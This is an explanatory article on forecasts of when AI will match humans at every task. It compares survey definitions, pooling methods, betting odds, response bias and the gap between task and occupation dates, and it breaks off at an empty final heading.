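# Will machine learning surpass humans at every task by 2050? Forecasts, public bets and their track record

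## What exactly is being predicted?

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when machines will be able to match or surpass people at the work people now do. Most such forecasts today concern machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Academic teams have surveyed researchers who publish at the field's main conferences. The website Metaculus pools estimates from anyone who registers, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of specialists and experienced forecasters. Many of the dates they give are near the middle of this century, and a few forecasters have bet money on theirs.

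A forecast for 2050 is hard to interpret without knowing what is supposed to happen by then. "Human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" have no agreed definitions, though people use them as if they did. Written definitions differ on whether machines must be able to do physical work such as plumbing, and on how much they may cost to run.

### Four definitions

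The most demanding survey definition dates from 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the questionnaire's instructions (AI Impacts, *2016 ESPAI questions printout*), respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts (2022), the research project behind the survey, used the same wording six years later.

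"Every task" includes folding laundry and repairing a heart valve. The jury clause excludes only an aspect of a task, not the whole task. On a natural reading, the machine doesn't have to be accepted as a juror, but it still has to weigh evidence better than one. Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had required only a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

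Some respondents in 2016 were instead asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) notes that occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. High-level machine intelligence therefore cannot come before full automation of labour, although respondents dated it decades earlier.

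*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a looser definition in its 2019 survey. Machines would collectively have to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. Economically relevant tasks were those in O\*NET, a widely used dataset of what current occupations require. Respondents could disregard work that law or culture restricts to humans, again with jury service as the example. The definition has no cost test, so a machine that did the work at ten times the wage would still count. The team also recontacted a smaller group from the 2016 survey, who answered the old question in its original wording.

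Metaculus's definition of superintelligent AI sets a higher bar for skill than either survey's. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how many months would separate a first, modest AGI from the first superintelligent system. That system must match or beat the best humans in each field at any task that people could do in 2021, from professional sport and serving food to psychotherapy and Nobel-worthy science. It may do so by designing other machines, such as one robot that plays football and another that operates on brains. If it lacks an ability, it must learn or invent it in less than seven days, with internet access and computing power similar to what other AIs of its time have. The definition exempts no task and sets no limit on cost. The forecast, which was 32.6 months in October 2025, counts from the creation of the first AGI, so it does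 not by itself give a calendar year.

The newest of the four, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves out physical work. The report covers a survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, against the standard of 2025, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The full definition is a better guide than the footnote on the same page, which paraphrases it as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

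| Definition | How good? | Physical work? | Cost? | What has to exist? | What is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Better than human workers at every task | Yes | Cheaper than people | The ability; use is irrelevant | Aspects where being human is itself the advantage, e.g. acceptance on a jury |
| 2019 survey | Better than the median paid worker of 2019 on over 90% of tasks | Yes | No test | The ability | Tasks reserved for humans by law or culture, e.g. jury service; up to a tenth of the rest |
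| Metaculus, superintelligent AI | As good as the best humans at any task people could do in 2021 | Yes, including sport | No test | The ability, or the capacity to gain it within a week | Nothing |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in each occupation | No | At most five times human labour | A product on the market | Physical occupations and tasks; up to a tenth of the tasks in each job |

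These definitions cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest. Software on general sale that outdid nearly every lawyer, accountant, programmer and other desk worker, at twice their cost, would meet the institute's standard even if no robot could fix a boiler. It would fail the 2016 definition both because machines could not fix boilers and because the software would cost more than the workers. It would almost certainly fail the 2019 definition too, since far more than a tenth of the tasks people do for pay require physical work.

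If cheap robots and software together beat the median worker at 95% of O\*NET tasks but never quite equaled the best surgeons, they would meet the 2019 threshold but not the Metaculus one. Someone who quotes dates from two of these sources as if they described one event is therefore comparing different things, and whether a forecast requires success at "every" task matters a good deal.

### Feasibility and adoption

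A technology can be feasible, meaning that someone could make it work, long before people adopt it. If a driverless lorry could carry freight more safely and cheaply than any driver, lorry driving would count as automatable under the 2016 wording, even if regulators had banned the vehicle and every driver still had a job.

For narrower tasks in the same questionnaire, AI Impacts defined feasibility more precisely. A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, implement it in less than a year. The main question had no such time limit.

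The institute requires the system to be commercially available, which comes closer to requiring adoption because a laboratory prototype would not count. But a product can be on sale and have few buyers, as might well happen if it cost four times as much as a human accountant. None of the four definitions requires anybody to lose a job, so a forecast of 2050 under any of them is not a forecast of mass unemployment that year.

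### Probability curves and the median year

Forecasters in these exercises give the probability that the event will have happened by each of several dates, such as 2030 and 2040, rather than naming a single year. Their answers form a curve that can only rise over time. In 2016 the researchers asked half the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half for the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions gave three points per person. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves into a single pooled forecast. The median year is the year in which a curve, one person's or the pool's, reaches 50%.

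The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Between 2050 and 2065, the probability rises by less than two percentage points a year, so the chance that AGI arrives in 2050 itself is roughly 2%. A forecaster with these estimates thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2050 as by then, and has no reason to be astonished if it arrives in 2039 or 2065.

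The proviso that AGI arrives before 2100, which "experts say 2050" leaves out, makes the date earlier. The same panel's median probability that AGI will arrive before 2100 is 80%. (Strictly, the question is whether most panellists will agree that it has.) Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if the proviso holds gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. A straight line between the stated points puts the year in which the overall chance reaches 50% in the later 2050s. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers, but the direction is clear enough.

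In other surveys, the same issue is hidden in the method. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually. They concede that this is, strictly speaking, wrong, since a respondent may think the event will never happen, and they advise caution about the far end of the curve.

A median also doesn't show the spread of a forecast. One forecaster may put nearly all the probability between 2045 and 2055, while another with the same median thinks both 2030 and "never" are quite possible. The pooled forecast of 2016 was widely spread, with a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine, or by 2025.

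Zhang and colleagues give another reason to prefer a curve to a single dated question. If someone puts a high probability on an event happening by 7 July 2020 and it happens on 14 July, the forecast scores badly on the deadline alone, though most people would call it close. A curve has a value for every date, so it can show how close the forecast was. A bet usually has one deadline, and missing it by a week loses the whole stake.

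### Odds and the break-even probability

A bet puts a price on one point of the curve. Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and has a probability *p* of winning. The average profit over many such bets would be *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*. Setting this to zero gives

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

the break-even probability. A bettor whose chance of winning is higher than this expects to gain, and one whose chance is lower expects to lose.

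In a bet at even odds, Ana stakes $100 that machines will meet the 2016 definition by the end of 2050, and Ben stakes $100 that they will not. Each risks $100 to win $100, so each breaks even on average with a 100/200, or 50%, chance of winning. Ana should want the bet only if she thinks machines are more likely than not to succeed by then, which means her median forecast is 2050 or earlier.

If Ben stakes $400 against Ana's $100, the odds are 4:1. Ana breaks even if her chance of winning is 100/500, or 20%, and Ben breaks even if his is 400/500, or 80%. If Ana thinks her chance is 35%, her expected profit is 0.35 × $400 − 0.65 × $100 = $75. If Ben thinks Ana's chance is 10%, his expected profit is 0.90 × $100 − 0.10 × $400 = $50. Both can expect a profit only because they disagree about the chance.

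Ana took this second bet even though she thinks she will probably lose it. Someone who knows the odds and sees that she took the "by 2050" side can infer that she puts the chance above 20%, if she is betting for profit, but not whether her median year is 2051 or 2090.

Any point on a forecaster's curve can be converted into fair odds this way. The panel's figures for 2039, 25% conditional on arrival and 80% for arrival itself, multiply to 20%, so fair odds for a bet on that year would be about 4:1. The formula assumes that the loser pays and that the staked money could not have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. These assumptions matter little over a few months but become important over 25 years.

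### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding who won a bet or whether a forecast came true. If they are poorly written, even a forecast that looks precise can be hard to judge.

Both surveys asked about fiction written by AI. In 2016 the milestone was a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York Times ...". In 2019 it was a novel that "reaches" the list. The later wording is easier to check because the newspaper publishes its list, though a bettor would still need to know how much a human editor may change. Under the earlier wording, an unpublished manuscript might qualify, and judges could disagree about whether it was good enough. Zhang and colleagues made such changes deliberately, replacing "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so that outcomes would be easier to establish. As a result, whether a milestone is met also depends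 on whether anybody tries to achieve it.

The main definitions are ambiguous in a similar way. Under the 2016 wording, a judge would have to decide where being human is "intrinsically advantageous". It clearly is for a juror, but the answer is less clear for a priest, a nurse at a deathbed or a professional footballer. Depending on how broadly the judge reads the phrase, it could exempt a large part of the economy or almost nothing.

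Narrow criteria remove the vagueness but can fail to measure what the question is meant to be about. A commenter in *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that a Metaculus question about AGI would resolve once a single system had solved four tasks, which would not be enough to automate all human work. Metaculus's superintelligence question has a related weakness. It counts months from the arrival of "weak" AGI, so any disagreement about that date also affects the answer.

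The Forecasting Research Institute resolves its AGI question by whether more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists. The votes are easy to count, but anyone betting on the question would be betting on the panellists' future opinions, and would want a clause covering what happens if the institute stops running the panel.

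## Where do the dates around 2050 come from?

Most of the dates near the middle of the century come from surveys. A research team asks a few hundred or a few thousand people for years or probabilities, then combines the replies. Some respondents may base their answers on a worked-out model of technical progress, but they don't have to. The date therefore depends on whom the team asks, how it words the question and how it combines the replies, as well as on what the respondents know about AI.

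### Surveys before 2020

Experts have not always favoured dates around the middle of the century. In 2006 the audience at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results alongside two small polls that gave much earlier dates. In one, 21 participants in a 2009 conference on AGI gave a 50% chance that machines would be doing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. In the other, 35 people at a 2011 conference gave 2050 as the date for human-level machine intelligence. Much of the difference probably comes from who attended. Many veterans of the field were at AI@50, whereas people who go to a conference on AGI usually already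 believe that it can be built.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, asking four groups when machines would match a typical human in most professions.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
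| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People usually quote this survey's result as "2040–2050", a range that covers all four groups' medians. The overall median is at the early end partly because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences. The median for the most-cited authors, arguably the most expert group, is based on 29 replies.

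Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven people ticked "never" when asked for the year of a 50% chance, so including them would probably change the 2040 date little. But 28 people, a sixth of the total, ticked it for a 90% chance, so the published date of 2075 covers only the respondents who thought the chance would ever get that high.

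In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed different people and used a stricter definition. They wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 authors answered (21%). The respondents' pooled forecast reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Grace and colleagues had expected a stricter definition to produce a later date, other things being equal. But they had also surveyed a different group and combined the answers differently, so nobody can say how much of the 21-year gap comes from the definition.

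Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a broader group in 2017. His medians, as Grace and colleagues report them, were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gave 2060, although its definition required machines to master only 90% of tasks and set no limit on cost. The easier target should have produced an earlier date, but the date was almost the same, which suggests that many respondents answer with a general idea of human-level AI in mind and give limited attention to the exact wording.

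### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so its results are the best record of how published researchers' opinions have changed. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so their result does not belong in the series.

| Survey taken in | Publication venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median year | Years ahead |
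|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

Published accounts of the 2022 result differ by a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the pooled forecast from the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which appears to conflict with the 2,778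 responses to the survey a year earlier.

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected time remaining until the event fell by 27 years. About eight years of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers predicting an earlier date. Most of that revision happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two, so some of the 12- or 13-year jump could reflect who answered rather than changed opinions. Wider invitations don't explain the further five-year shift between 2023 and 2024, because both surveys covered the same six venues, although the response rate fell.

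The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, before they had seen any of the systems released in 2025 and 2026, so it was already old when it was published. Portfolio also reports the team's warning that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues the sample was drawn from.

A smaller, more recent poll gives a much rougher estimate. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a survey of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for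 a total of about two-thirds. Respondents chose from a list of periods and gave no probabilities, and the definition requires neither physical work nor low cost. The result therefore can't be added to the table above, but it does show how early a date a looser question can produce.

### How the answers become one date

A respondent to the AI Impacts survey might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To get a probability for every year in between, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers that control its shape and how far it stretches. They choose the numbers that minimize the squared distances between the curve and the three stated points. Two numbers usually cannot match three points exactly, so the curve misses some of them slightly.

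The researchers then average the curves, one year at a time. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the machines will exist by year *t*, *F*₂(*t*) the second's, and so on for *n* respondents, the pooled probability is

*P*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

This pooled curve can reach 50% in a year that no respondent would pick as their own 50% point. Suppose Carla gives a 50% chance that such machines will exist by 2035 and 90% by 2050, while Dev gives 10% by 2050 and 50% by 2090. Their average for 2050 is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%, so a survey of the two would report a median of 2050. Neither would consider a bet at even odds on 2050 fair, though the pooled forecast implies that it is.

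If the researchers had averaged the two median years instead of the probabilities, they would have got a date between 2062 and 2063 from the same replies.

They could also take the middle reply for each year rather than the average. If a third respondent gives 20% by 2050, the average of the three is 40% but the middle reply is 20%. Averaging gives more influence to people with strong views, especially at the early end of the curve. If one respondent in five gave a 50% chance by 2027 and the other four gave zero, the average would be 10%, the same as in the 2023 survey. A reader might think the whole profession sees a small chance by 2027, when a minority could account for most of that 10%.

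Grace and colleagues cite good evidence that a combined forecast tends to beat that of a randomly chosen individual, but this evidence doesn't establish how forecasts should be combined. They also drew a band of uncertainty around their curve by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The band shows how much the curve might shift if other researchers of the same kind had responded, but it can't show whether the whole profession is wrong in the same direction.

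### The panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 estimate of 2050 is the median of its expert panel's replies, not an average of curves. The institute put the same question to superforecasters, whom it selects for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and their median was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

The experts' overall chance of about 40% by 2050 comes from multiplying two medians, which is not always accurate. For example, three panellists might put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of arrival by 2050, if it happens this century, at 20%, 50% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two figures gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

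If the same three had given their second set of answers in the opposite order, their overall chances would be 90%, 40% and 6%, and the median would be exactly 40%. The shortcut works when the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely enough for 40% to be a reasonable estimate.

The panel's date is harder to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2042. The institute's definition is easier to meet in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows a system to cost up to five times as much as a person. The institute also asked its question more than a year after AI Impacts did, in a period when the researchers' dates had been getting earlier. Both differences should make the panel's date earlier, yet it is eight years later, and it would be later still without the proviso about 2100. The choice of respondents and the way of combining their answers must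 together have outweighed both differences. This is a good reason not to treat "experts say 2042" and "experts say 2050" as two measurements of the same thing.

The superforecasters' date is within three years of the experts', which is mildly reassuring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists a common worry about surveys of AI researchers, that people who choose the profession may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Superforecasters have no such attachment, but they can read the published surveys, so their date is not fully independent. Their track records also come from questions that resolve much sooner.

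### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers can ask for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening (the fixed-probability version) or for the chance that it happens by a given year (the fixed-year version). Someone with a settled forecast should give answers to both that fit the same probability curve.

When survey respondents are asked for the probability of an event by a given year, their answers tend to imply later dates than when they are asked for the year in which it reaches a given probability. For example, a researcher might name 2045 when asked for the year of a 50% chance, but say 30% when asked for the chance by 2045. Grace and colleagues found a difference between the two versions in every one of their prediction questions, and had already seen it in their pilot studies. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so differences between the people answering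 each version are unlikely to explain it.

One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% or 90% invites respondents to assume that it will get that high. Someone asked about a named year can simply give a low probability. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that either version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two, and their 2061 date falls between the dates that each version alone would have given. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability question, which may partly explain why their date is earlier.

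The dates shift far more when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. In the December 2024 survey, respondents put the full automation of labour at 2098, 56 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not reply. Suppose those who replied gave a pooled chance of 50% by 2042, and the rest would have given 40%. The figure for everyone invited would then be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%. The low response rate distorts the result only if the two groups would answer differently.

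After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues collected public information on their respondents and on 399 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't responded. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin, so any of those traits is unlikely to have biased the results much. The researchers' views on the future of AI could still have differed between the groups, because public profiles don't show them.

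AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains how the team tries to keep researchers' opinions from affecting who takes part. The team pays respondents and sends repeated reminders, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". That year 15% took part, compared with the roughly 10% that an analysis of 199 surveys, cited by Grace, would predict for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. She accepts that some researchers stay away because of their views, though she thinks they are few. Most of her checks, however, concern the survey's questions about human extinction. They show that worried researchers don't account for those answers, which is reassuring about the sample but doesn't directly test the dates.

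Her figures do show one bias that affects the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond in 2023 as researchers in general, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A fully representative survey would therefore have given an earlier date, but the difference is probably small. If 40% of the people invited were in this group, for example, they would make up about 34% of the respondents.

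Forecasts differed widely by region. In 2016 the pooled forecast of respondents who had studied in Asia reached 50% after 30 years, while that of respondents who had studied in North America reached it after 74. For China and the United States the figures were 28 and 76 years. The two regions almost agreed on some nearer-term questions, and both expected machines to be able to drive a truck in a little over ten years. They disagreed on others, such as automated retail sales, which the Asian group expected in ten years and the North American group in twenty.

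Differences in knowledge of the field probably don't explain this gap, because Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's date. People with similar expertise, reading the same papers, gave answers more than 40 years apart, and the headline date of 2061 depended on how many people from each group were in the sample.

This fits a more basic doubt about expert forecasts of AGI. Researchers know how current systems work, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, none has a record of predicting AGI correctly, so nobody can use past accuracy to judge whose probabilities to trust. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because governments have to act on some guess about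 the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guess.

### A range instead of a year

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (December 2024), Tom Adamczewski proposed that survey teams stop presenting a median year as their main result. He reanalysed the replies from 2023, merging the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. He also drew curves that pass exactly through each person's answers, and used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average.

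| Treatment of the 2023 replies | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, exact curves, middle respondent | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median year moves by 26 years even though the replies are the same. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve mattered little, so nearly all of the change must come from merging the questions and using the middle respondent.

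Both choices are debatable. Merging makes sense if tasks and occupations are two descriptions of one event, and he objects that the press has mostly reported the task date, which is earlier. But if respondents thought they were different events, the merged date refers to neither. He says he is "quite uncertain" which method is best, and he chose the middle respondent because taking the middle probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability. Averages lack this property, which is why Carla and Dev's replies could produce both 2050 and a date in the 2060s.

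Adamczewski's advice on reporting is easier to accept than his numbers. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, quotes the wording he recommends, which gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. As a shorter version, he suggests saying that experts think it most likely to happen between those two years. That version omits the 20% chance of arrival before 2048, which is too large to leave out.

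Even the full range understates how much the respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, a quarter were below 25% and at least a quarter were at 100%. A commenter on Grilo's post took the 100% figure as a sign that the respondents weren't really experts, and Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. But some of this apparent overconfidence may come from the method. Adamczewski notes that no one answered a question about 2103 directly, so a respondent who said 90% by 2050 might be at 100% only because the analysis extended the curve.

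The headline date from the institute's panel is 2050, but in the same 20%–80% format its forecast runs from about 2039 to 2100. Those are the years by which its experts' overall chance of AGI reaches about 20% and 80%.

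## Why does the word "every" push the date back?

Machines can't do every task until they can do the hardest one. If they master contract law in 2032, laundry in 2035 and surgery in 2060, the date for every task is 2060. Adding a task can delay that date but can't bring it forward. So a definition that covers all human work can't be met before the same definition without physical work.

The chance that machines can do every task by 2050 can't be higher than the chance that they can do any one of them. A forecaster who gives robots a 30% chance of matching human hands by then can't give more than 30% to machines doing every task, however confident the forecaster is about software.

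### A hundred kinds of task

Suppose all work divides into 100 kinds, and machines have a 95% chance of mastering each kind by 2050. If the outcomes are independent, so that success at one kind is no guide to success at another, the chance of mastering all of them is 95% multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

If the 100 kinds stand or fall together, the chance is 95%.

If machines have a 95% chance of mastering each of 100 kinds of task, they fail at five on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are independent, machines will almost certainly fail at a few kinds. If machines can only master all the kinds or none, they have a 95% chance of mastering all 100. With independent outcomes, they would need a 99.3% chance at each kind to have an even chance of mastering them all.

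The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say there is a 90% chance that researchers find a general method that gives machines a 99.9% chance at each kind of task, and that without it they have about a 51% chance at each. The overall chance for any single kind is still 95%, but the chance for all 100 is now 81%. The 0.1% risk of failure that remains for each kind, repeated across 100 kinds, lowers the figure from 90% to 81%.

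### One learner or a hundred machines

A language model can draft a contract, fix a program and plan a lesson, and a better way of training it will often improve all three. People are general in a similar way, since someone who trained as an electrician could have used the same brain to learn law. Independence would make sense if engineers had to invent a separate machine for each job, as they did with the dishwasher and the combine harvester, because better dishwashers did nothing for farming.

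Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a more exact version of this argument. Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, he lists what should be enough to build a neural network that can do any cognitive task a brain can do:

- about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second to run it, roughly the brain's own speed;
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, which is what a brain performs in 30 years;
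- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found, which must be compact because it fits in the genome.

In March 2025 Erdil thought that developers could already supply everything except the algorithm for most tasks. If he is right, most cognitive tasks require the same missing algorithm, and finding it will bring progress on all of them. The brain proves that such an algorithm exists but gives little idea of how long it will take to find.

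Some direct evidence also suggests that abilities improve together. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the dataset of occupations used in the 2019 survey. Across all models, the workers judged that a manager would accept 60% of responses without edits. The figure ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. The team also compared the leading models of 2025 with those of the previous two years and found gains of about the same size on short and long tasks. They call this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master one group of tasks after another.

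But the team used GPT-4 to pick the tasks, and kept only those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the worker's time. This ruled out physical tasks such as fitting a boiler. The results support the idea that AI improves at written tasks together, but they leave open whether physical tasks will follow. AI can also improve at many tasks together without mastering them all at the same time, as shown by the 19-point gap between legal work and repair.

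The 95% figure is a much better guide than 0.6% for desk work, but a forecaster considering all work has to ask which tasks the general method might miss.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have always predicted that full automation of labour will come several decades after high-level machine intelligence, although logically it should come no later.

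| Survey taken in | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between tasks and occupations is smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

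In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,714 people answered a question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations. Each person saw only one of the two questions, so no individual researcher gave contradictory answers. But the survey team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views, and their answers cannot both be right.

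The survey team doesn't know what causes the gap. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, considers possible explanations and finds none fully satisfactory, though some are much better than others.

The gap is probably too large to be explained by the questions' different assumptions about disruption. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the occupation group may have allowed for wars and pandemics. But the 2023 forecast for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. To push the 50% date for the same event back to about then, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance that something permanently stops AI research before the event happens. According to the LessWrong post, most people also probably didn't read the wording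 closely enough to notice the difference.

Another possible explanation is that the phrase "full automation of labour" may have made respondents think of adoption, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. If so, they were predicting that employers would keep hiring people for half a century after machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their answer about truck driving, in the same block of questions, counts against this. In 2016 they expected it to become fully automatable in a little over ten years. If they were adding decades for employers to change their habits, they should have added them for truck drivers too.

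Respondents apparently didn't expect robotics to be the main obstacle to full automation, which counts against the idea that they took "tasks" to be mental and "occupations" to include physical work. In 2023 the survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and most of the common answers were jobs done largely at a desk. Computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sport with 39.

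The earlier questions in the survey may better explain the difference. The occupation group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of a job that would be among the last to go, before answering the question about all occupations. The task group first estimated dates for four narrower achievements from a list that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. Respondents expected most of the achievements on that list within ten years. So the occupation group had just been thinking about very hard jobs, while the task group had mostly been thinking about easier tasks.

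The 2016 figures fit this account fairly well. Grace and colleagues give separate results by the region where respondents took their first degree. The European group expected AI research to be automated in 80 years, the Asian group in 109 and the North American group in 124, roughly as far off as full automation. The Asian group even put full automation at 104 years, about five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible if AI research is an occupation.

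The LessWrong post's own best guess is a related one, that respondents may think of a task as something narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task. To check this, the post proposes asking some people both questions, or testing whether respondents who happened to draw harder examples gave later dates for "every task". The second check needs only the existing data.

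A reader commenting under the post suggests instead that some respondents put the date far in the future because machines that do every job, including those of managers and politicians, would be in charge. This may be true of a few people, but "every task" also includes managing and governing, so the same reluctance should have delayed both dates.

If the examples did cause the gap, the dates around 2047 are probably too early as forecasts for every task, because nobody asked the people who gave them to look for the task that would take machines longest to master. The 2023 results offer weak evidence of this. Respondents put solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, but "every task" only 24 years away. The evidence is weak because mostly different people answered the two questions, and a respondent could reasonably doubt that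 human workers can solve those problems at all.

The occupation dates are even less reliable as numbers. In 2016 the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years, by which respondents seem to have meant "a very long time". Half the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so for them any date after 2073 comes from the curve fitted to their answers. The pooled date has also shifted by decades from one survey to the next.

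### What machines can do in late 2026

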